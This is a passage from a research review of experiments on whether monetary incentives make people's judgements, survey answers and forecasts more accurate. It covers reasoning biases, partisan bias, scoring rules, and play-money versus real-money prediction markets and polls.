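Pay has a similar effect on the conjunction fallacy, which is the mistake of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. In the standard example, participants read about Linda, a former student activist, and many think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Across experiments with 3,276 participants, pay raised the average share of correct answers from 45% to 55%, an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. Larger sums worked no better than smaller ones. Most of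 the studies found no significant effect, which is unsurprising because a study needs almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

Such a difference could matter a lot to a group that decides by majority vote. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. At 55%, it is right about 84% of the time. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the benefit would usually be smaller.

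These findings conflict with the Nairobi results less than they seem to. Enke and colleagues also found an improvement of about 0.20 standard deviations on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Their data cannot rule out an effect of that size on the easier versions of the base-rate and card problems, where it would be an increase of 9 or 10 percentage points, but do rule it out on the abstract versions, where it would be 6 to 8 points. The comparisons also differ, since the pooled experiments compared some pay with none, while the randomised comparison in Nairobi was between a small bonus and a very large one.

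Pay therefore seems to help a little with mistakes that people can catch by thinking again, and hardly at all with problems they don't know how to solve. Even the small gain may not hold for every mistake that people can catch. *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025) cites a test by Lawson and colleagues of six classic biases, in which incentives raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

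### Correcting for missing studies

Small average effects are vulnerable to publication bias, because researchers and journals may prefer positive results. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 published economics studies. They converted the estimates to partial correlations, which measure the link between pay and performance on a scale from −1 to 1, and found an average of 0.046.

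An imprecise study needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance, so if researchers tend to report only significant results, the least precise studies will show the largest effects. To correct for this, Cala and colleagues measured the relationship between precision and effect size and used it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Most of their methods, including several that make weaker assumptions, gave a corrected average of about 0.02. One method implied that significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

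Laboratory experiments were the exception, with a corrected correlation of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14). For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. That is somewhat smaller than the effects on reasoning problems, but the confidence interval includes them.

Most of the studies behind the average of 0.02 measured school grades, charitable behaviour such as giving blood, or performance in games, and fewer than a tenth of the estimates concerned work, so the average is not an estimate of how pay affects judgement. Still, the gap between laboratory and field is a reason to be cautious about applying the reasoning experiments to ordinary workplaces.

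A similar gap appears in research on pay that people receive in advance and lose if they perform badly. Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, found signs of publication bias and reported that presenting pay as a possible loss raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but by only 0.02 in the field. These results concern productivity, so they are only indirect evidence about whether judges with a stake are more accurate.

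### When payment makes performance worse

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that payment can crowd out intrinsic motivation, the interest or enjoyment people find in a task itself. Someone who solves puzzles for fun may start to see them as a job. If the pay is too low to make up for the lost enjoyment, performance falls. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) reports nine earlier meta-analyses of whether rewards erode intrinsic motivation.

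The best-known example of small payments lowering performance is Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They gave 160 people 50 questions of the kind found in IQ tests. Everyone received 60 Israeli shekels (about $17) for taking part. One group got no bonus, while the other three earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels (roughly 3, 29 or 86 cents) for each correct answer. The groups on the two higher rates scored best, with almost identical results. The 3-cent group scored lowest, significantly below the group with no bonus.

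Dessi and Rustichini (2011) contrast two possible explanations for this result, the "incomplete contract" and "informed principal" hypotheses. Under the first, people who receive a fee with no further terms may feel that they owe a reasonable effort, whereas people offered 3 cents per answer learn from the price what their effort is worth. Under the second, people treat the offer as a clue to what the experimenter knows about the task. They may, for instance, take a high bonus as a sign that the task is difficult and lose confidence. Enke and colleagues looked for this loss of confidence in Nairobi and did not find it.

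Differences between people mattered at least as much as differences in pay. In Rydval and Ortmann's reanalysis of the experiment, which appears on the blog Decision Science News, the middle-ranked participant answered 24 questions correctly in the 0.1-shekel group and 37 in the 1-shekel group. Within the 1-shekel group, the lower and upper quartiles were also 13 correct answers apart. In each of the two high-pay groups, the best participant outscored the worst by as many as 34. An employer might therefore gain more by choosing the right people than by raising pay.

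If crowding out were common, pay should do the most damage on enjoyable tasks. A widely cited meta-analysis by Weibel and colleagues found this pattern. But in the economics studies that Cala and colleagues collected, the average correlation before any correction was higher for appealing tasks (0.069) than for unappealing ones (0.025). They suggest that the division may be unreliable, since some people enjoy what others find dull. They also suggest that rewards could distract people from either kind of task.

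Very large payments might worsen performance by making people nervous. Professional basketball players, for example, make a smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season. Dan Ariely and colleagues (2009) tested large payments on tasks such as throwing darts, fitting pieces into a frame and memorising sequences. A summary by the consultancy Zviran reports that they offered participants 4, 40 or 400 rupees for reaching targets, with the top sum worth nearly five months' pay. The groups offered 4 and 40 rupees performed about equally well, and the group offered 400 rupees did worst on nearly every measure.

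Self-consciousness can easily spoil a throw, but there is less reason to expect it to spoil an estimate that someone has several minutes to consider. In Nairobi, scores on the two abstract problems were slightly lower with the $130 bonus, but neither drop was statistically significant. For judgement tasks, then, the evidence better supports the worry that very large bonuses waste money than the worry that they reduce accuracy.

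### Payment and overconfidence

Judges often have to state how sure they are as well as what they think, and pay can affect the two differently. Bröder and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 128 and 129 participants. Participants studied 60 words and, after each one, estimated the chance that they would recall it later. All earned money for the words they recalled. Half could also gain or lose up to 5 cents per word depending on their prediction.

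The researchers paid participants for recalling words as well as for predicting accurately, because someone paid only for predictions could memorise six words, give each a 100% chance of being recalled, give the other 54 words 0% and collect the full bonus. They paid 5 cents for the first word recalled, 6 for the second, 7 for the third and so on, so that after the first word, recalling another always earned more than a wrong prediction could cost.

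In the first experiment, the average prediction was 50% in the group with the prediction bonus and 38% in the group without it. Both groups recalled between 36% and 39% of the words, so participants without the bonus were almost perfectly calibrated on average, while those with it overestimated their recall by 14 percentage points. The bonus group was better at telling which words they would remember, but this improvement was much smaller in the second experiment and no longer statistically significant. The bonus group was overconfident again in that experiment, by 9 percentage points.

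The result is harder to interpret because the payment rule was a version of the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration both upwards and downwards. A participant who thought her chance of recalling a word was below half would maximise her expected payment by predicting 0%, and participants recalled fewer than half the words. Such exaggeration would not necessarily have raised the average prediction, so the payment rule may not fully explain the result.

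The second experiment also tested a known illusion. People expect to remember words in large type better, although type size has little or no effect on memory. Participants with the bonus were fooled about as much as those without it.

Bröder and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which rewards for accuracy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Lebreton and colleagues found this when participants judged simple images, and the effect grew with the size of the reward. Participants' overconfidence fell somewhat when they faced penalties for inaccurate confidence ratings instead of rewards for accurate ones. One suggested explanation is that the prospect of winning money puts people in a good mood, which they mistake for a sign that they are right.

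## Experiments that pay for honest reports of belief

In the reasoning experiments, pay could help only if people worked out something they would otherwise have missed. Other researchers have tested whether pay gets people to report what they already know.

Many of these experiments have used political surveys, because supporters of rival parties often disagree even about published statistics. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) gives an example from a 1988 US election survey that asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%, mostly under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats agreed. Democrats who believed that unemployment had not fallen were sincerely mistaken. Those who knew it had fallen but didn't want to give Reagan credit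 were answering expressively, using a factual question to show which side they were on.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

Prior and colleagues ran experiments in two nationally representative US surveys, one completed by 618 people in 2004 and the other by 1,511 in 2008. Each survey included five questions on subjects such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. Randomly chosen respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. Another group in 2008 received no bonus but read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could.

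George W. Bush, a Republican, was president during both surveys, so a Republican who underestimated unemployment made an error that flattered his own party, and so did a Democrat who overestimated it. The researchers measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers with flattering errors minus the percentage with unflattering ones. Across both surveys, pay reduced this bias from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The 2008 results also show the effect of the appeal:

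| 2008 survey | No bonus or appeal | Appeal | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering errors | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Unflattering errors | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Partisan bias, in points | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The appeal reduced bias about as much as the money did, and it cost nothing. However, the standard error of each reduction was nearly 4 points, so the two effects could still differ considerably. The appeal barely changed the share of correct answers. Some people seem to have overcorrected, replacing an error that favoured their party with one that didn't. This could still help an organiser who averages the answers of a mostly Democratic crowd, because fewer of the errors would be in the same direction.

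Half of the 2008 respondents saw versions of the questions that mentioned President Bush. The incentives had about half as large an effect on them as on the other respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues reached a similar result with different questions and samples. They ran one experiment in a large election survey in 2008 and another with online workers in 2012. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' answers by slightly more than half. The two teams' figures are not directly comparable because Bullock and colleagues left out questions on which unpaid partisans already agreed.

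### Hidden knowledge or extra effort

These results don't prove that partisans had been giving answers they knew to be wrong, because being paid for correct answers may also make people think harder. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might sincerely guess that it is high because Republicans are in charge. If she can earn $2 for a correct answer, she may distrust that guess and try to remember what she has read.

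Among respondents who got no incentive, those who knew more about politics gave more biased answers. With an incentive, this relationship disappeared, while respondents who knew little about politics hardly changed their answers. We would expect this pattern if well-informed partisans had been holding back what they knew, but extra effort could also explain it, because well-informed people have more to remember when they try harder.

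The timing data are also inconclusive. In 2008, the median screen time was 9 seconds with no incentive, 22 seconds with the appeal and 30 seconds with pay. People may have taken longer only because they were reading the additional instructions.

In their second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid people for answering "don't know". If a correct answer to a question with four options earns $1 and "don't know" earns 30 cents, a random guess earns 25 cents on average. Someone with no idea therefore does better to admit it, while someone confident will still answer. The partisan gap shrank further when "don't know" earned money, so many answers that flattered a party seem to have come from people who knew they didn't know the answer, rather than from people who were hiding the truth or firmly believed something false.

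The distinction between sincere and expressive answers may also be less clear than it seems. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, note that political scientists widely accept that people make up many survey answers on the spot. For example, someone who had never thought about the deficit before the interview had no earlier belief to conceal.

Researchers can also look at what people do. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes a study by Erik Peterson and a co-author in which people chose news to read, and their choices matched the partisan slant of the media they normally used. People who use different news sources could sincerely come to believe different things. Peterson cautioned that partisan gaps might shrink more on topics where being wrong has serious consequences.

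### Paying people to judge headlines

Validators are more likely to judge a claim someone else has made than to answer a question about the unemployment rate. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans in total. Participants judged whether each of 16 political headlines, half of them true, was accurate. In an earlier test, Democrats had found eight of the headlines more believable than Republicans did, and the reverse was true of the other eight. Some participants could earn a bonus of up to $1, depending on how many headlines they judged correctly.

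In the first experiment, with 462 people, the bonus raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. Nearly all of the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the party participants opposed. Participants accepted 38% of these without the bonus and 52% with it. The bonus had no significant effect on how often they believed false headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured, so it would have done little to help an editor who mainly wanted to keep out false stories.

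The main result held in the three later experiments, including one with a sample matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. In that experiment, Rathje and colleagues removed the name of the news source for some participants, to check whether pay simply led people to trust well-known outlets. The effects looked smaller without the names, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was more than chance.

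Incentives can also make judgements less accurate. In the second experiment, some participants could earn up to $1 for identifying headlines that members of their own party would like. This imitated social media, where people gain approval by posting what their friends agree with. Participants who could earn both this bonus and one for accuracy scored 10.4 out of 16, compared with 11.0 for those who could earn only the accuracy bonus. Those offered neither bonus scored 10.0.

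One objection is that participants may have reported what they expected fact-checkers to say rather than what they believed. To address this, the fourth experiment included a group who received no bonus but read a short text about the value of accuracy. They accepted 44% of the true headlines that suited the other party, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% among those who could earn the bonus. This suggests that money isn't essential, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the researchers had told this group they would see their accuracy at the end, which also gave them a reason to guess what a fact-checker would say.

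### Claims that people have not seen before

If partisans often know the truth and choose not to say it, pay should change their answers less when they can't know whether a claim is true. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, turned 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals into short messages and reversed the meaning of half of them. Few people outside the relevant fields would have known the results.

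In the first study, 350 online workers judged which messages were true. Half received a flat fee. The others could also gain 10 cents for each correct judgement and lose 10 cents from their bonus for each mistake. This incentive reduced the partisan difference in which messages they accepted as true by about a third. In the second study, the researchers raised the amount to $1.50 per message, but the reduction was only 22%.

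The third study tested whether people were using their politics to break ties when they had no idea. Rating a message false earned nothing and cost nothing, so anyone who was unsure had a safe choice. Rating a message true earned a sum if it was true and cost a sum if it was false. If the gain is a and the loss is b, a risk-neutral participant should rate a message true only when she thinks the chance that it is true exceeds

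b / (a + b)

In one group, participants gained $1.50 or lost $0.50, so a 25% chance of being right was enough to break even. In another they gained $0.50 or lost $1.50, which raised the threshold to 75%. If people were only guessing in line with their politics, those in the second group should have taken the safe choice, and the partisan difference should largely have disappeared. Most of it remained, so Stein and colleagues conclude that participants held many of their mistaken beliefs sincerely and with confidence. Some answers were probably still guesses, because compared with no pay, the partisan difference on false messages was 44% smaller under the harshest terms but only 25% smaller when the gain and the loss were equal.

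| Experiment | Material | Payment | Reduction in partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, both surveys | Economic statistics | $1 or $2 per correct answer | 47% |
| Bullock and colleagues | Political facts | Small sums for correct answers | Just over half |
| Rathje and colleagues, first experiment | News headlines | Up to $1 in total | 31% |
| Stein and colleagues, first study | Unfamiliar research findings | Gain or lose 10 cents per message | 34% |
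| Stein and colleagues, second study | Unfamiliar research findings | Gain or lose $1.50 per message | 22% |

The experiments measured bias differently, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Pay appears to have had the largest effect on answers about economic and political facts, which partisans had the best chance of knowing. The results for headlines and unfamiliar findings are similar, which counts somewhat against the idea that bias is especially hard to reduce when a claim is new. In all of these experiments, a substantial part of the partisan difference remained after people had a financial reason to be honest.

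### Elaborate payment rules and plain questions

The political experiments used simple bonuses, but economists who want people to state probabilities often use more elaborate payment rules, including the lotteries that theorists recommend for risk-averse judges. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) compared two of these rules with a flat fee of 20 cents per answer among 470 US online workers.

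One method was the binarized scoring rule, in which a quadratic score sets the chance of winning a prize. The other was a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. A participant reports the probability that a statement is true, and a computer then draws a number between 0 and 100. If the number drawn is higher than her report, she enters a lottery with that percentage chance of winning the prize. Otherwise, she wins the prize if the statement is true. Suppose she believes 70% but reports 90%. If the computer draws 80, she misses a lottery with an 80% chance of winning and instead wins only if the statement is true, which she thinks is 70% likely. Reporting too low a probability can also reduce her chance of winning, so honesty is her best strategy.

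Participants first judged events with known odds, such as rolls of a die. The elaborate rules took longer to explain, and average accuracy did not differ between the three groups. Only less-educated participants were more accurate under the elaborate rules. With about 155 people in each group, the researchers designed the study to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. They could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect of pay in the pooled reasoning experiments.

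The rules did affect answers when people judged factual statements and estimated how much others knew. Participants on the flat fee were the most likely to answer exactly 50%, and those on the binarized rule were the least likely. An answer of 50% can express real uncertainty, but it is also an easy way to avoid thinking. Burdea and Woon therefore suggest that an elaborate rule may be worth using for difficult or unfamiliar questions, because it encourages people to form an opinion.

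According to a research blog's summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a later comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method and the binarized rule both produced larger errors than simply asking. The errors were more systematic under the binarized rule. People who were good with probabilities made fewer errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, but not under the binarized rule.

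Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that explaining the incentives of the binarized rule, which is designed to make honesty the best strategy, could make reports less truthful. A participant who would have stated her belief if simply asked may look for a clever answer when she sees a table of payments.

In *Experimental methods*, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) surveyed the wider literature and concluded that complex payment rules do not systematically perform better than unpaid questions. They suspect that participants don't understand the rules well enough to see why honesty pays. They prefer simple bonuses, such as a prize for guessing exactly how many people out of ten will make a certain choice. They present this preference as a conjecture, because few researchers have compared simple bonuses with either complex rules or unpaid questions.

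Proper scoring rules reward people for reporting their beliefs honestly, but an honestly reported belief can still be wrong. Laboratory studies reviewed by Burdea and Woon suggest that these rules elicit beliefs that better predict what participants go on to do, but are no closer to the truth.

### Paying for inflation forecasts

*Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024) tested an accuracy bonus on a question that central banks regularly ask the public. In September 2024, the researchers asked 1,000 Americans what inflation would be over the next year. Half could earn up to $10 for this forecast, with the payment halving for each percentage point of error. The others answered without an accuracy bonus. The researchers set the payments so that all groups could expect to earn about the same.

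The average forecast was 6.1% without the bonus and 2.7% with it, while professional forecasters expected 2.1%. The bonus also reduced disagreement, lowering the standard deviation of the forecasts from 23.8 to 17.0 percentage points. The researchers wrote up these results before they knew the actual inflation rate, so they could show that the bonus moved forecasts closer to those of professionals, but not that it made the forecasts more accurate.

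Several findings suggest that people offered the bonus tried harder. They spent longer on their forecasts, gave fewer round numbers, and gave better answers to an unpaid question, on the same page, about inflation over the past year. Partisan loyalty isn't needed to explain these differences, since many people would probably give a careless answer about inflation if they had nothing to gain from accuracy.

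In another part of the study, participants saw the forecasts of Federal Reserve officials and then divided 100% between ranges of possible inflation rates. Those with a bonus for this task received $10 multiplied by the probability they had given to the correct range. Their answers were more concentrated around the official forecast, which Drobot and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had learned more from it. But under this linear scoring rule, participants maximize their expected payment by putting all 100% on the range they think most likely, so some of the added concentration may be exaggeration.

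### When people look up the answer

Some people who try harder will look up the answer online. In a German online survey, Grewenig and colleagues (2022) found that pay improved answers about school spending but not about average earnings. Simply encouraging people to search the web had much the same effect as paying them, which suggests that the paid respondents looked up the answers.

Other teams have tried to prevent or detect searching. Prior and colleagues limited respondents to 60 seconds per question in 2004 and initially to 45 seconds in 2008. Their results barely changed when they left out slow responses or people with fast internet connections. In the inflation study, people offered the bonus were only slightly more likely to say that they had searched. Some may have searched without admitting it, however, and a quick search would also explain why their answers about past inflation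 improved.

Searching contaminates the results for a researcher who wants to know what voters believe on polling day. Voters don't get $2 for checking the unemployment rate before they vote, so the researcher learns little about the beliefs behind their choice from answers they looked up for the money. But a magazine that pays a validator to check whether a bridge opened in 1932 wants her to consult the records rather than rely on her memory, so pay that leads her to search more is working as intended.

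Searching can make a large crowd less useful, however. If 100 people estimate a city's population from memory, many of their errors will cancel out, but if they all copy the same outdated web page, their answers contain no more information than one. The magazine might do better to pay three people to check different sources. Searching also helps only when someone has already published a reliable answer. A worker who scores well on questions she can look up may therefore be no better than anyone else at judging a claim that first appeared this morning.

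## Prediction markets compared with play money and with simple polls

In the experiments described so far, researchers paid people for their own answers. In a prediction market, money also affects whose opinion counts. Researchers have compared real-money markets with play-money markets to find out how much of a market's accuracy depends on money. They have also compared markets with prediction polls, in which forecasters state probabilities and a formula combines them.

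### Real and play money on the same games

In 2003, Emile Servan-Schreiber ran a play-money exchange called NewsFutures. He challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to bet that real-money markets were more accurate, and Wolfers staked a bottle of Californian wine against a French one (Servan-Schreiber, 2026, *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*). With two colleagues, they settled the bet by comparing NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money exchange.

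In *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues recorded each exchange's last price before noon on game day for 208 American football games. They also entered both sets of prices in an online contest in which 1,947 people stated probabilities for the same games and earned points under a quadratic scoring rule. The table converts the contest points into Brier scores.

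| Forecast | Average Brier score | Rank after 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| NewsFutures (play money) | 0.219 | 11th |
| TradeSports (real money) | 0.219 | 12th |
| Average of all contestants | 0.227 | 39th |
| 50% for every game | 0.250 | – |

By the end of the 21-week season, NewsFutures had risen to sixth and TradeSports to eighth, so Servan-Schreiber won the wine. The two-place gap means very little, because the exchanges' average scores over the 208 games differed by less than 0.02 contest points per game, and a correct forecast of 60% earned 36 points. An equally weighted average of the contestants' forecasts also beat about 98% of the contestants. Most of the markets' lead over a typical fan therefore came from combining many opinions, which doesn't require money.

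The researchers suggest that two effects of money may have cancelled out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information. But some real-money traders are rich because of inheritance or skill at something other than forecasting, whereas people could build a play-money fortune on NewsFutures only by forecasting well. A few had accumulated 20,000 times their starting allowance, which gave them far more influence over prices than a newcomer had. They could also bid this play money for monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars, so they were not trading purely for fun.

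If play money gradually shifts influence towards better forecasters, a play-money market should become more accurate as it ages. In *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, Gruca, Berg and Cipriano looked for such an improvement on the Hollywood Stock Exchange between 1999 and 2002 and found no significant one. They suggest that the arrival of less knowledgeable traders may have hidden it. They also found no significant difference between the exchange's forecasts for 19 films and those of the real-money Iowa Electronic Markets, but 19 films are too few to reveal a small difference.

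A simpler explanation for the football result is that newspapers and television had already examined every team in detail, leaving little for traders to discover. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) found that the Las Vegas betting market predicted final scores in professional football only 1% more accurately than a poll of enthusiasts and 3% more accurately than a statistical model with three parameters.

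NewsFutures traders could also look up the odds that other people had set by betting real money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues doubt that the two exchanges simply copied bookmakers, because their prices differed by 3.4 percentage points on average. But traders could have started from the published odds and adjusted them slightly. The same problem affects STOCCER, a play-money exchange for the 2006 football World Cup. Luckner (2008), in *Predictive Power of Markets*, found that its forecasts were about as accurate as the odds of two German betting companies, which anyone could have consulted. Play-money markets may therefore do well partly because their traders can see odds set with real money.

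### Events outside sport

*Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) compared real-money TradeSports with play-money NewsFutures on a wider range of events. It found no significant difference for team sports, but real money was significantly more accurate for events outside sport, such as political nominations and the direction of financial markets. Luckner describes the advantage as slight. The advantage did not come from heavier trading, since an average of 201 contracts were traded on TradeSports, compared with 7,600 on NewsFutures. Rosenbloom and Notz speculated that team sports were different because traders took cues from betting odds.

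A real-money exchange and a play-money exchange may also differ in their fees, rules and members. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, avoided some of these differences by studying 44,169 trades on iPredict, which offered both kinds of contract. Play money was slightly but not significantly more accurate across all the trades, while real money was significantly more accurate for contracts on the same events.

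A reversal like this can happen if play-money traders choose easier questions. Suppose real-money markets score 0.08 on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones, while play-money markets score 0.10 and 0.22. Lower scores are better, so the real-money markets are more accurate on both kinds of question. But if 80% of the play-money trades and only 30% of the real-money trades concern easy questions, the overall scores are 0.124 for play money and 0.164 for real money, which makes the play-money markets appear more accurate. Comparing both kinds of market on the same events removes this problem, but it doesn't ensure that the same sort of people trade in both. People willing to deposit their own money may already know more.

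Servan-Schreiber disagrees that money helps on harder questions. In his 2026 column responding to defenders of the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, he describes Hypermind, a play-money market he launched in 2014. He tracked its prices on four political events in 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election. By his account, Hypermind was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, two real-money markets.

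However, Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind, and four events are a very small sample. Several of the results surprised most observers, so a market could have scored better just by being less sure of the favourite. Hypermind shows that a market can forecast well without traders risking their own money, but its traders still have a small financial incentive, because it distributes $5,000 a year in prizes in proportion to their play-money profits.

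Real money had a modest advantage over play money in comparisons on matched events outside sport. We would expect this if money mainly encourages research, since research is worth more when nobody has already published good odds. But the evidence comes from a few exchanges, and none of the researchers controlled who traded.

### Three ways of paying traders

During the 2006 World Cup, Luckner ran an experiment at the University of Karlsruhe that controlled who traded. He randomly divided 60 students into three groups of 20, and each group traded with play money on the last 20 matches. Every match had three contracts, one for each team to win and one for a draw after normal time. The winning contract paid 100 units of play money.

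Luckner paid all three groups an average of €50 per person in real money, but divided it differently in each. In one group, everyone received a fixed €50. In another, the three most successful traders won €500, €300 and €200, and the rest got nothing. In the third, each trader received a sum proportional to the final value of their holdings.

| Payment | Trades | Matches with the right favourite | Average price of the actual outcome |
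|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1,520 | 7 of 20 | 41 |
| Prizes for the top three | 962 | 9 of 20 | 52 |
| Proportional to holdings | 1,319 | 4 of 20 | 27 |

The group with proportional pay did worse than random guessing among the three outcomes, which would get about seven matches right. Luckner had expected proportional pay to work best, because every good trade increased a student's earnings.

Its prices were also far too low. One of the three outcomes had to occur, so their prices should have added up to about 100, but they added up to only 53 on average. A trader who could buy all three contracts for 53 would be certain of making 47, but there were never enough offers to do this.

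Luckner attributes the low prices to risk aversion. Before the tournament, 50 of the students chose between safer and riskier lotteries, and nearly three-quarters chose more cautiously than someone who cared only about average winnings would. Students on proportional pay could lose money on any trade, so they offered little for contracts. Luckner also required everyone to trade a minimum amount each week, and some students probably sold cheaply to avoid being left with a worthless contract. In the prize group, a cautious trader was unlikely to finish in the top three. The prizes seem to have offset the students' risk aversion, although prizes for rank can also encourage traders to take too many risks.

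Luckner reports that the prize group picked significantly more winners than the proportional group (9 out of 20 compared with 4 out of 20, p = 0.024). A standard chi-square test on those counts gives p = 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Each group also traded in a single set of markets, where one or two bold students could have moved many prices. The experiment is stronger evidence that proportional pay can fail in a small market of cautious traders than that prizes work best. Luckner notes that public real-money markets may attract people who like risk, and that these people might respond differently.

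The students on fixed pay traded more than either of the other groups and well above the weekly minimum. They had no financial reason to trade that much and presumably enjoyed it. But they made no trades on four matches, so their market produced no forecasts for those matches.

### Random assignment to a market or a poll

A larger set of experiments took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants forecast geopolitical events, such as whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, used the tournament to compare ways of collecting forecasts.

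Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls and compared their forecasts of 261 events over two seasons. The markets were continuous double auctions, in which traders posted offers to buy and sell, and a trade took place when two offers matched. Forecasters in the polls stated probabilities, alone or in teams whose members could share information. The researchers ranked traders by play-money earnings and poll forecasters by Brier scores.

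Participants who made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a $250 gift certificate, and nobody's pay depended on accuracy. The comparison therefore tests two ways of collecting and combining judgements, but provides little evidence on whether traders would have done better with their own money at stake.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But when the researchers used a statistical formula to combine the team forecasts, the result was more accurate than the market. The polls had their largest advantage early in long-running questions. Tetlock told Penn Today that, according to theory, markets should "always win" (*Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*).

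The winning polls had two advantages over the market. The researchers' formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and team members could discuss the questions with each other. Traders could learn from prices, but they couldn't tell from a price why someone had bought. The comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

### Asking traders what they believe

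Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed most of these differences by collecting both kinds of forecast from the same people. In a Good Judgment Project market, 535 people traded on 113 yes-or-no questions, and each trader had to state the probability of the event before confirming an order. The researchers could then compare the market price with a combination of the traders' stated beliefs.

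The Brier scores in this study are the sum of the squared errors for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", so they are twice as large as they would be under the definition used so far. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

The simple average of the beliefs scored 0.283, much worse than the market's 0.227. The researchers then applied a formula that they had developed using other forecasters' data from an earlier season. Each step made the combined forecast more accurate:

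| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| More weight for forecasters with good records | 0.217 |
| Average moved away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

The formula discarded most old forecasts, because forecasts become less useful as news arrives. It then gave much more weight to accurate forecasters. Each forecaster had a rating between 0.1 and 1 based on past accuracy, and the formula raised this rating to the fourth power, so a forecaster rated 0.5 counted for one-sixteenth as much as one rated 1.

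The last step made the combined forecast more confident. If p is the weighted average, the formula replaces it with

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

so 70% becomes about 84%. This adjustment is called extremizing. It can help because people often have different pieces of evidence. Suppose one forecaster knows that a country has moved troops to its border, and another knows that it has recalled its ambassador. Each might put the chance of a conflict at 70%, and so their average is 70%. Someone who knew both facts would reasonably give a higher figure.

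The final score of 0.210 was not significantly better than the market's 0.227. The difference is about the same as giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. However, the average of the combined beliefs and the market price was significantly more accurate than the price alone, and better on 85% of the questions. The traders' statements must have contained information that was missing from the price.

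Stated beliefs were most useful when there was little trading and the answer was still months away. In the first half of the time each question was open, the combined beliefs scored 0.232 and prices scored 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. Dana and colleagues considered whether traders had avoided distant questions to keep their play money free, or whether some had posted offers that nobody accepted. Neither explanation fitted the data well. For example, beliefs attached to unmatched orders did not make the combined forecast more accurate.

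A few people also did much of the trading. The ten most active traders placed about a third of all orders, and the top 50 placed 60%. This concentration is useful if the busiest traders know the most, but the formula used their records of accuracy directly.

These results don't show that a poll could replace the market. The forecasters saw the current price before they stated a belief, and they stated one only when they wanted to trade. They weren't paid for their answers, but most would already have thought about the question in order to trade sensibly. The simple average of their answers did much worse than the price, so an organiser who planned only to poll people and average their answers would have been better off with the market.

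### Better markets and better forecasters

How a market handles trades can matter as much as the choice between a market and a poll. A continuous double auction needs two willing traders for every trade, while Hanson's market scoring rule always offers a price.

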